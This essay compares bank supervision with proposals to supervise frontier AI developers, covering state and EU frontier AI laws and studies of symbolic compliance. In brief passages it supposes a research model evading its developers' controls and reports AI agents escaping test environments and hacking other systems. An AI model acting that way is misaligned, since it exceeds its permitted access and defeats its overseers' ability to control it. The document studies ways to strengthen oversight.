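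Banks can also be more candid with their supervisors, because American law lets them give examiners legally privileged documents without losing the privilege against anyone else. A hospital that records its sepsis model's failures may create evidence that a patient's lawyer could use against it. The law protects some reports that hospitals prepare for patient-safety organisations, but a hospital that is unsure whether its test results would be protected has a reason not to test the model.

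A bank that ignores its supervisor for long enough can lose its charter. A hospital can lose its licence or its federal funding, although a regulator will hesitate to close a hospital over a poor predictive tool. Most employers that use hiring software have no comparable licence to lose. In Colorado, they will normally get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that AI agents also lack an equivalent of the capital with which a bank absorbs losses. The Federal Reserve researchers adapt a formula that banks use for credit losses, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan lost and the amount owed. For an AI agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the harm can spread. They apply this approach to agents that sort patients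 as well as to finance. Their model also implies that monitoring cannot replace prevention when harm is irreversible. This result follows largely from their assumption that a reviewer can't intercept the harmful action, but the assumption is realistic for some medical and engineering decisions. For those decisions, testing before use should transfer better than comparing predictions with results afterwards.

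## Bank-style supervision for frontier AI developers

Other sectors have adopted rules from finance, mostly without the kind of examiners who supervise banks. Several writers propose both rules and examiners for frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Officials would have access to the companies' internal operations and could act on what they found before anything went wrong.

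### Supervisors with access and discretion

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that many of the worst risks from AI are still speculative, so strict rules written now could block useful products and soon become outdated, but a government that waits for proof may be unprepared. Wills would give officials two powers that bank supervisors already have. One is routine access to non-public information, by reading internal documents, observing meetings and interviewing staff at all levels. The other is discretion over how to respond, from informal advice to delaying a product.

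The legal basis for Wills's scheme would be a prohibition on, for example, training a model with more than a set amount of computing power without submitting to supervision. Supervisors would start by collecting regular reports on safety measures and test results, and might at first do little more than pass good practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. If tests showed that a new model sometimes gave useful advice on making a biological weapon, the company would no longer decide alone whether its safeguards were good enough.

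*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the paper behind Wills's essay, sets three conditions for using supervision: no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the goal. Wills thinks frontier AI meets all three. The first is the most doubtful, because compulsory audits might bring many of the same benefits while giving officials much less discretion, and no American state has tried them for long enough to tell.

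*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that laws should cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Bank supervision already works this way, since examiners oversee the whole bank. The approach suits AI because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and a law that applied only at release would not cover that use.

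### A permanent team for each laboratory

A more intensive version, dedicated continuous supervision, would assign a permanent team to each major laboratory, as American agencies do for the largest banks. This is meant to cover the periods between model releases, when developers do less safety testing but some of the worst events could still happen. For example, someone might steal a model, or a model that helps with AI research might evade its developers' controls.

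Each developer's supervisory team would receive frequent reports and automatic data feeds, ask unscheduled questions and occasionally investigate in depth, for example by repeating a surprising safety test. It would also learn how the developer works, which is hard to do in a short annual visit. Teams of 20 for each of five developers would cost $50 million a year, assuming $500,000 per person. Fees on a few very large companies could cover that, but the approach would be far too expensive for thousands of smaller ones.

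Permanent teams have weaknesses. Supervisors who spend years with one company may start to see things its way. They also depend on the company to select and explain information, because a team of 20 could not read everything. A team that concentrates on one company may also miss a danger that several share. Bank supervisors try to limit these problems by rotating staff, making them wait before they join a firm they have overseen, and examining the same issue at several firms at once.

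### Safety buffers for internal AI

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) focuses on dangers that laboratories share. Macro-prudential regulation protects the financial system as a whole rather than individual banks. Mehta would apply it to the AI that laboratories use for their own research, testing and production. The proposal addresses two gaps. A laboratory may discover a danger that no one acts on in time, and similar weaknesses may build up at several laboratories without any of them noticing the pattern.

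A government clearinghouse would collect reports from laboratories, outside testers and independent researchers. It would send them to expert groups on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models, each of which would have agreed in advance how to respond. The clearinghouse would also look for links between reports, such as the same attack defeating safeguards at two laboratories. Mehta suggests two bodies in the US Commerce Department but acknowledges that neither can compel anyone to report, so the scheme would begin as a voluntary pilot.

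The main financial tool that Mehta borrows is the capital requirement. A bank with riskier assets has to fund itself with more of its owners' money, which absorbs losses. Similarly, a laboratory with riskier AI would need stronger safeguards. Mehta measures the potential damage from a model by multiplying three numbers:

compute at risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores between 0 and 1. In Mehta's example, a laboratory trained an internal research agent with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The agent scores 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach, and multiplying the operations by both scores gives 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the laboratory disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the scores are uncertain. The scheme uses the top of each plausible range, 0.85 and 0.25, which raises the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the strictest tier's threshold of 5 × 10²⁵. A laboratory could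 narrow the ranges by disclosing more.

A second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and their access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

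The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the laboratory is 412 short. The national institute would need 1,030 more hours to close the gap with its present access, but only 412 with full access. The formula therefore gives the laboratory a reason to grant independent testers more access.

The third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar conditions. The agent scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. The laboratory would have to restrict the agent's network access, stop it from changing production software until an independent audit, freeze the number of users and commission an independent evaluation.

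The first measure is flawed because Mehta scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. If a competitor built a system twice as autonomous, the agent's score would halve even though the agent would be no safer. Even the cautious estimate would then fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵, well below the strictest tier. Mehta also proposes a separate index that would tighten requirements when capabilities surge, which might offset this effect. A fixed scale for autonomy would avoid it.

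Mehta acknowledges limits to the comparison with banks. Auditors can't check an AI capability against a balance sheet, no market price reflects a laboratory's risk, and AI can change within weeks. If safeguards fail, no institution can step in as a central bank does with emergency loans. The scheme's numbers might therefore create false confidence. Mehta replies that a pilot would test them before anyone relied on them, and that the scheme borrows the function of bank rules rather than their form.

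Laboratories would also have an incentive to manipulate their scores, as banks did with their own risk models. The Basel Committee responded by setting a floor, so a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what a standard method gives. Mehta would have laboratories publish their own figures and standardised ones.

### Banks and laboratories compared

A legislature could remove some of the differences between banks and AI laboratories by passing a law, but others would prevent certain supervisory tools from working even if the law allowed their use.

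| | Bank | Laboratory | Type of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Needs a charter and can lose it | Needs no licence under the new state laws | Practical |
| Routine access | Examiners can read internal records | Mostly reports what the law lists | Practical |
| Confidential findings | Long-standing protections for what examiners learn | Protection for some reports only | Practical |
| Measurable loss | Decades of defaults and failures | No record of the catastrophes that matter most | Fatal, for now, to precisely calibrated buffers |
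| Capital | Owners' money absorbs losses | Money can't reverse deaths or retrieve a stolen model | Fatal to capital as protection against catastrophe |
| Orderly closure | Authorities can transfer deposits and sell assets | Can switch off its own systems but not stolen copies | Fatal once copies escape |
| Similar firms | Thousands | A handful | Fatal to statistical comparison, practical for comparing methods |

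A licence is less useful to a supervisor if the only penalty is revoking it. Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), writes that the early OCC could close a bank that broke the law but had few milder options, so it often did nothing. Congress added cease-and-desist orders in 1966 and civil fines in 1978. An AI supervisor would likewise need the intermediate steps that Wills describes, such as delays and required changes.

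The lack of measurable loss is partly an argument for supervision. Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, points out that nobody can directly observe a bank's risk of failure. An environmental agency can measure a factory's emissions, but a bank regulator can't check whether a bank has a 1% chance of failing. Regulators therefore set rules for things they can observe, such as capital, and supervisors look for banks that follow the rules while taking more risk than regulators intended. For example, when an early capital rule exempted credit lines of up to a year, banks offered many lines of just under a year. A laboratory could similarly train a model just below a compute threshold.

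Bank regulators can base their capital rules on past losses, but AI supervisors would learn little about the risk of catastrophe even from several years without one. If each of five laboratories had a 14% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of four years without one would still be about 5%. Supervisors could use Mehta's buffers to rank models or decide which to examine first, but not to establish that any model was safe enough.

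### Failures of bank supervision

The best evidence against copying bank supervision comes from banking, where Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after quadrupling in size within a few years. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so most of its depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. The bank had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. It had no chief risk officer for most of its last year.

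SVB's reported capital was well above the legal minimum because the rules let it ignore most of those losses. When its own risk models gave worrying results, it changed the models' assumptions instead of its practices. Supervisors saw some of the problems but were slow to act. Tarullo finds that they concentrated almost exclusively on SVB's process for managing liquidity rather than on its worsening ability to pay depositors. On 9 March customers withdrew over $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Supervisors of AI laboratories could make the same mistake if they reviewed safety procedures more closely than the AI models themselves.

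Tarullo thinks such failures will recur even under leaders who favour strict supervision, partly for political reasons. In 2006 the agencies proposed guidance on risky commercial property lending, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the following years, many after heavy losses on such loans. An official who delayed a popular AI model would face similar complaints, and nobody would know whether the delay had prevented an accident.

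Another problem is expertise. The combined assets of the five largest American bank groups grew from about $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, and their business became far more complicated, while the number of OCC examiners rose by only about 27%. Frontier AI is changing even faster, and a government would have to recruit its supervisors from the same small group of specialists that the laboratories hire from.

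It is hard to hold supervisors to account for how they use their discretion. Banks notice when supervisors demand too much and know how to complain, but the public can't see when they demand too little. Senior officials' attempts to control examiners can make matters worse. The priorities they set turn into a checklist, which examiners follow to protect their careers. Examiners may bother a bank about trivial items on the list and overlook a new danger that isn't on it. This objection is particularly serious for AI, because finding unfamiliar dangers is one of the main reasons for having supervisors.

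Tarullo is less convinced by the usual account of capture, in which supervisors are lenient because they hope for a better-paid job at a bank. Banks probably prefer to hire rigorous people, and research suggests that they recruit supervisors for their expertise. This is less reassuring for AI, because a bank examiner can choose among thousands of employers, while an official who antagonised two frontier laboratories might lose a large share of the available jobs.

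Political control is a further risk. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the legal protection that kept presidents from dismissing the heads of the FTC without cause. Tarullo expects the ruling to extend to the OCC and the FDIC. An AI supervisor under direct presidential control might be lenient when the president wanted faster growth. Mehta worries that a government could instead use safety powers to punish a laboratory it dislikes or to demand secret access to its systems. Mehta's proposed remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the data, court review, and powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

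Wills accepts most of these dangers but argues that careful design can manage them. A supervisor could have a mandate limited to the most serious risks and strong security for the information it receives. Some specialists would accept lower pay for the chance to serve the public and make important decisions. Supporters can also cite Tarullo, who reads the research as showing, on the whole, that supervision makes banks safer. He notes that the public learns about supervision's failures but usually not its successes. He also rejects replacing supervision with much stricter rules, which would probably reduce lending or push it into less regulated firms.

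The best reply is that there are only a few frontier laboratories to supervise. For the eight most important American banks, the Federal Reserve combines supervisors with economists and market specialists. Tarullo thinks this arrangement is better at finding new risks but too expensive to extend to thousands of other banks. Expense is a much smaller obstacle for a few laboratories. However, the arrangement doesn't solve the checklist problem, since some staff told Tarullo that even this programme had become rigid.

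Tarullo's most promising reform would have an AI system search for warning signs and require supervisors to report how they dealt with each one. A supervisor of AI laboratories would face an awkward choice about which system to use, because the best one would probably come from a company it supervised.

### Three state laws

American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers that are much weaker than any of these proposals. California passed the first, SB 53, which the California State Assembly's analysis describes as "very light-touch". The governor signed it in September 2025, after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

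The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Any such developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and manages the risks of using its models internally.

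New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as sharing a core template.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
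| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |

The New York deadline and fine come from The Paypers' report on the act, and the Illinois figures come from the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

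Illinois copied wording from California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's definition of an affiliated company. An earlier version of the bill also repeats California's definition of a frontier AI framework, as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points to a clause that encourages developers to match industry best practice but doesn't require it. California's law has the same clause, and two legislatures are unlikely to have written such a non-binding provision independently.

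California's governor had called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, six months before California's first annual summary of incidents was due, so Illinois could not have based its decision to copy SB 53 on the law's results. A common text spares developers from following three different sets of definitions, as the NAIC's bulletin does for insurers.

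Banking seems to have had little influence on the content of California's SB 53. The state's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough. SB 53 made the practice mandatory. MAS and the FSB likewise based their AI guidance largely on what firms were already doing.

SB 53 contains a form of deemed compliance. California's emergency services office may accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as the state's, but it must withdraw its acceptance if the standard no longer qualifies. This avoids the weakness in Colorado's old exemption for banks, which depended on federal guidance staying strict. A separate Illinois bill would have accepted a developer's safety protocol if the developer agreed to be bound by safety requirements under the EU's AI Act.

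Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the annual audit as Illinois's main addition. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first such requirement in the country. According to Wilson Sonsini, the auditor can see material the developer removed from its published documents and must report whether the developer "substantially complied". Legislators changed the provisions on auditors' qualifications and trade secrets after Anthropic and others raised concerns, Rewind 93.5's *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* reports. Developers will also pay fees to cover the cost of administering the law, much as many banks pay for their own supervision.

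### Disclosure or supervision

Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This improves on self-reporting, but a compliance audit is narrower than an examination. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that gives dangerous biological advice in more than 20% of tests. An auditor can check that the company ran the tests and kept its promise. A supervisor could also ask why the limit wasn't 1%, and delay the release until the company had a good answer.

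California's SB 53 comes closest to routine supervisory reporting in its rules on developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. But the developer writes the summary, and the law doesn't let officials inspect the underlying tests, interview the staff who ran them or order changes. Only the attorney general can seek a fine for violations. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the law's $500 million revenue threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

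By Wills's definition, these state laws mainly require disclosure, although they also make developers keep their published promises. They could still make supervision easier to introduce later, because officials who receive the same kinds of report from every large developer will learn what to ask for next.

The European Commission's powers are much closer to supervision than anything in the three state laws, because they combine access to the model with a choice of remedies. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate their models, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models,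 block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). These powers would be more like bank supervision if the Commission examined models routinely rather than only when it suspected a problem.

The first test may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. Mehta also thinks the Act largely excludes AI that a laboratory builds purely for its own use. If that reading is right, the Commission can't inspect some systems that California already receives reports on.

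## Whether adopted expectations change conduct or only paperwork

California can fine a frontier AI developer for breaking its own published safety framework, but a developer whose framework promises very little can comply without changing what it does. A bank can do the same with a vague validation policy, and a government with a banking law that nobody enforces. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied this gap between what organisations adopt and what they do.

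### Ceremony and the meaning of compliance

In 1977 John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures as a kind of ceremony. A school needs certified teachers and an approved curriculum to look like a proper school and keep its funding, whether or not these help children learn. If the approved structure gets in the way of daily work, managers keep the two apart and avoid inspecting the work too closely. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. A bank does something similar if its committee for approving AI models keeps minutes of every meeting but never rejects a model.

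Lauren Edelman studied how organisations influence what the law means. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not explain how an employer could show that it treated people fairly. Employers responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, opening equal opportunity offices and setting up complaint procedures. Judges gradually accepted these structures as evidence of fairness, often without asking whether they worked. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues examined 1,024 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference increased over time. The same could happen with AI guidance, because MAS, the FSB and California's legislators all based their texts largely on what firms were already doing.

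Decoupling usually means that an organisation doesn't do what its policy requires. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) extends the idea to organisations that follow their policy faithfully without getting the intended benefit. Bromley and Powell argue that this gap between practice and result has become more common, because demands for accountability push organisations to carry out what they adopt even when nobody knows whether it works.

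### Both gaps in one requirement

Suppose a bank has 40 AI tools and a policy that someone independent must validate every model before use. An examiner who looked closely might find this:

| What the examiner finds | Tools | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| The bank says the tool is not a model | 10 | The policy does not apply, if the bank is right |
| No validation | 4 | Refusal to comply |
| A report that repeats the developers' own tests | 12 | Symbolic compliance |
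| Thorough independent tests, but losses stay the same | 5 | Gap between practice and result |
| Thorough independent tests and lower losses | 9 | Substantive compliance |

The policy covers 30 of the tools, and 26 of those have a report, so compliance measured by reports is 87%. But validators actually tested only 14 of the 30 (47%), and losses fell for only nine (30%).

Stricter enforcement would help with the 12 copied reports but would do little for the five tools whose losses stayed the same. The validators may have tested those tools carefully on past borrowers, while the losses came from loan officers who had stopped questioning the tools' suggestions. The supervisor would need a different rule for these tools, perhaps one about how staff use them, because more testing on past borrowers would not measure that.

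The ten tools outside the policy are hard to judge. The bank may be right that a chatbot isn't a model, and SR 26-2 excludes generative AI anyway. But a bank can relabel a model to avoid testing it. An outsider who sees no report can't tell whether the bank is breaking a rule or has no rule to follow.

### German banks' internal models

Under the Basel II standard, which took effect in Germany in 2007, a bank could use its own models to calculate how much capital it needed for its loans. A higher estimate of a borrower's chance of default required more capital, so banks gained from low estimates. Before using a model this way, a bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and get the supervisor's approval. It then had to validate the model every year. These conditions were binding, unlike the expectations in SR 11-7.

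Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether banks estimated default risk honestly. Of the 1,603 German banks in their data, 45 chose to use internal models, and these banks moved their loans onto the models in stages as supervisors approved each one. A company could therefore have one loan from a bank whose estimate determined its capital requirement and another from a bank whose estimate did not yet affect its requirement. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year.

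For the same company in the same year, estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower than estimates that did not. On an unsecured loan of €10 million to a typical borrower, the bank would hold about €519,000 in capital. Correcting the estimate would raise that to between €585,000 and €609,000.

The error was largest where banks had most to gain from it. Banks reported an average default risk of 0.06% for the quarter of loans they rated safest under the new system, but the actual default rate was 0.53%. Banks with little capital to spare estimated a lower default risk than stronger banks did for the same company. Banks also charged higher interest on loans under the new system, which suggests they knew these loans were riskier than they reported. If they had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of the loans, an increase of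 76%.

Banks could do this without tampering with an approved model. The estimates did not fall when an existing loan moved to the new system, and the bias was greater in loans that banks made after the reform. Loan officers may have left unfavourable judgements, such as doubts about a company's managers, out of the information they fed into the models. A validator who checked only a model's equations would have missed such omissions.

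The other 1,558 banks kept the standard method, as the rules allowed. The study doesn't find that the 45 banks refused to have their models approved or validated. Their annual validations may have been a formality, which would be symbolic compliance. Or the validators may have worked honestly and still missed the bias, which would be a gap between practice and result. Loan data don't show which explanation is right, because they don't record how the validators worked.

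The study covers business loans of at least €1.5 million in one country up to 2012. The €34.7 billion figure is rough and comes from a period that included a recession. But the study compares loans to the same company in the same year, so the comparison doesn't depend on the state of the economy. This makes the study the strongest evidence available on what banks do with validated models.

### Basel standards in East Asia and poorer countries

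Governments can comply symbolically too. In *Governing Finance* (2008), Andrew Walter studied how Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand adopted international financial standards after the Asian crisis of 1997–98. The IMF and foreign investors wanted reform, so open refusal would have been risky. Full compliance would also have been risky, because strict rules on recognising bad loans could have exposed weak banks as insolvent. A common response was what Walter calls mock compliance, in which the government adopts the standard in law but supervisors overlook violations, other officials obstruct enforcement or firms ignore the rule.

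Walter expects mock compliance where a standard is burdensome for private firms and outsiders can't easily check whether they follow it. The four countries broadly fitted this pattern. They complied best with standards for publishing economic data, which place little burden on firms and which any investor can check. Compliance was worst in corporate governance, where controlling shareholders had a lot to lose and outsiders could see little of what happened in the boardroom. These conclusions are a specialist's judgements from detailed case studies, which are better for explaining how mock compliance works than for measuring how common it is.

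In *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), Emily Jones and colleagues study eleven jurisdictions in Africa, Asia and Latin America to explain why poorer countries adopt Basel standards. The Basel Committee designed the standards for large international banks, and supervisors in poorer countries often lack the staff to apply the more complex parts. Jones and colleagues find that reputation explains much of the adoption. Politicians want to impress foreign investors, as in Rwanda, where the government hopes to build a financial centre. Banks that expand abroad want foreign supervisors to trust the supervisor at home. Supervisors also learn at international meetings what their peers are doing, and they get advice from the IMF and the World Bank. A country could adopt the standards for any of these reasons without expecting them to make its banks safer.

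Ethiopia openly kept older, simpler rules, which broke no obligation because it is outside the Basel Committee. Angola is closer to mock compliance. It adopted international standards partly to repair relations with the foreign banks its own banks relied on for dollars, but enforcement against politically connected banks remained weak. The chapter on Angola takes its title from "for the English to see", a Portuguese expression for things done only for show.

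A country that adopts only the simpler parts of a standard is harder to classify. An assessor may record it as partly compliant, even though partial adoption may be sensible for a supervisor with few specialists. A country that copies the whole text could get a better grade but supervise its banks less well. Small supervisors that draw on AI guidance from London or Singapore will face the same choice.

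### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives that score more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule people's conclusions. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, depending on how each describes its own decisions.

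In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) recruited 155 students to search 391 employers' websites and job listings for the audits, as job applicants would. The students searched in October and November 2023 and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. The sample came mostly from employers that had hired Cornell graduates, so it favoured professional jobs. The law was also only a few months old at the time.

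The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing document, including that an employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool was exempt, might still be looking for an auditor or might have hidden the report where no applicant would find it. They coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. Of 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

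In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish it. The results that were published look suspiciously good. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7, below the 0.8 that American employers use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail this test.

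An employer with a bad audit result may have a financial reason not to publish it. Suppose it thinks publishing carries a 10% risk of a discrimination lawsuit that would cost $5 million, an expected cost of $500,000. The maximum fine for not publishing is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. Even at that maximum, publishing would be cheaper only if the city had more than a 90% chance of catching the employer.

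The risk of being caught was small. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that most of the state auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible agency, and that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company.

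The state auditors also rechecked the agency's review of 32 companies with published audits. The agency had found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the companies' auditors, the data and how the companies published the results. This is better evidence of symbolic compliance than the missing reports are, because these companies had accepted that they should publish something. However, the state auditors did not prove the violations, and the companies may have had defences.

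Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the agency no power to investigate without a complaint. The state auditors concluded that the agency could do so but rarely did. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations without waiting for complaints, or to investigate the potential violations fully.

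The law did change some employers' conduct, though perhaps not as its sponsors intended. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some stopped using the tools altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using them only for jobs in New York. Such an employer complies fully without having an audit to publish. Whether its applicants are better off depends on whether its recruiters are less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure that.

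An employer can also publish a proper audit and keep using a biased tool, because Local Law 144 sets no limit on bias. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the local law relies on applicants to read the audit and decide whether to apply. None of the reports the students found explained the results well enough for an applicant to make that decision. Better enforcement alone would not close this gap between practice and result. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, which could provide some of the missing evidence on outcomes.

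### AI developers' voluntary commitments

AI developers have made most of their safety commitments voluntarily. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House, including testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. Companies scored 53% on average, with scores ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

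The average score for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero might have neglected its security, or it might have had good security and kept the details secret, which it was free to do because it had never promised to publish them. The commitment might also have hardly applied to it, since some of the companies mostly build products on other developers' models. The scores therefore measure public evidence of compliance, and they can't show whether a company would have done the same things without the commitments.

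At a 2024 summit in Seoul, developers also agreed to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and twelve did. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not by itself explain the low scores.

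The frameworks were particularly weak on the independent challenge that SR 11-7 recommended for banks. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and most did not mention a senior executive responsible for risk. Many used phrases such as "may consider", which left important decisions to the company's discretion. A company can claim to have considered something without acting on it, so this wording makes symbolic compliance easy and refusal to comply almost impossible to prove.

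Stelling and colleagues scored only what the companies wrote, so a careless developer with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a short framework. SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which was one of those scored.

Six companies that signed in Seoul had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. Two of them, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), still had none in summer 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Alibaba and DeepSeek also had none, but they had never signed, so only Mistral and Z.ai had failed to keep a promise. A count of missing frameworks would not show this difference.

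xAI is the clearest case of a developer not doing what it had written. In its framework, the company promised to share the results of safety evaluations, yet it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the customary document reporting them. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyberattack tests. The final version, published in August, left the thresholds out. Edelman's theory describes organisations gradually shaping what a law means, but a company can change rules it wrote itself much faster.

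Such changes are common. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold as AI that substantially accelerates research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. The company dropped this figure from the next version, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

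Zhu also checked how many changes a reader could have discovered from the developer's own account of the revision. Published accounts did not individually identify 64% of the material changes. They described some of these in general terms and did not mention others, which made up 30% of the material changes, at all. They did not individually identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu notes that this pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's theory, in which organisations display what looks good, but does not infer that anyone intended to hide anything. The people who write these accounts may simply be more interested in the new provisions.

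Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification for material changes. Readers could not identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect, but a developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu proposes requiring a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would also work. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, though not for the largest.

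The 64% figure depends on judgements about when a change counts as announced. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help code the documents, which included Anthropic's own, and no other person coded them independently. Recoding a sample with two other Claude models gave rates of 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's coding of the same sample. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment was more robust. But a weaker text does not always mean weaker safety work, because a developer may have removed a promise it had never kept.

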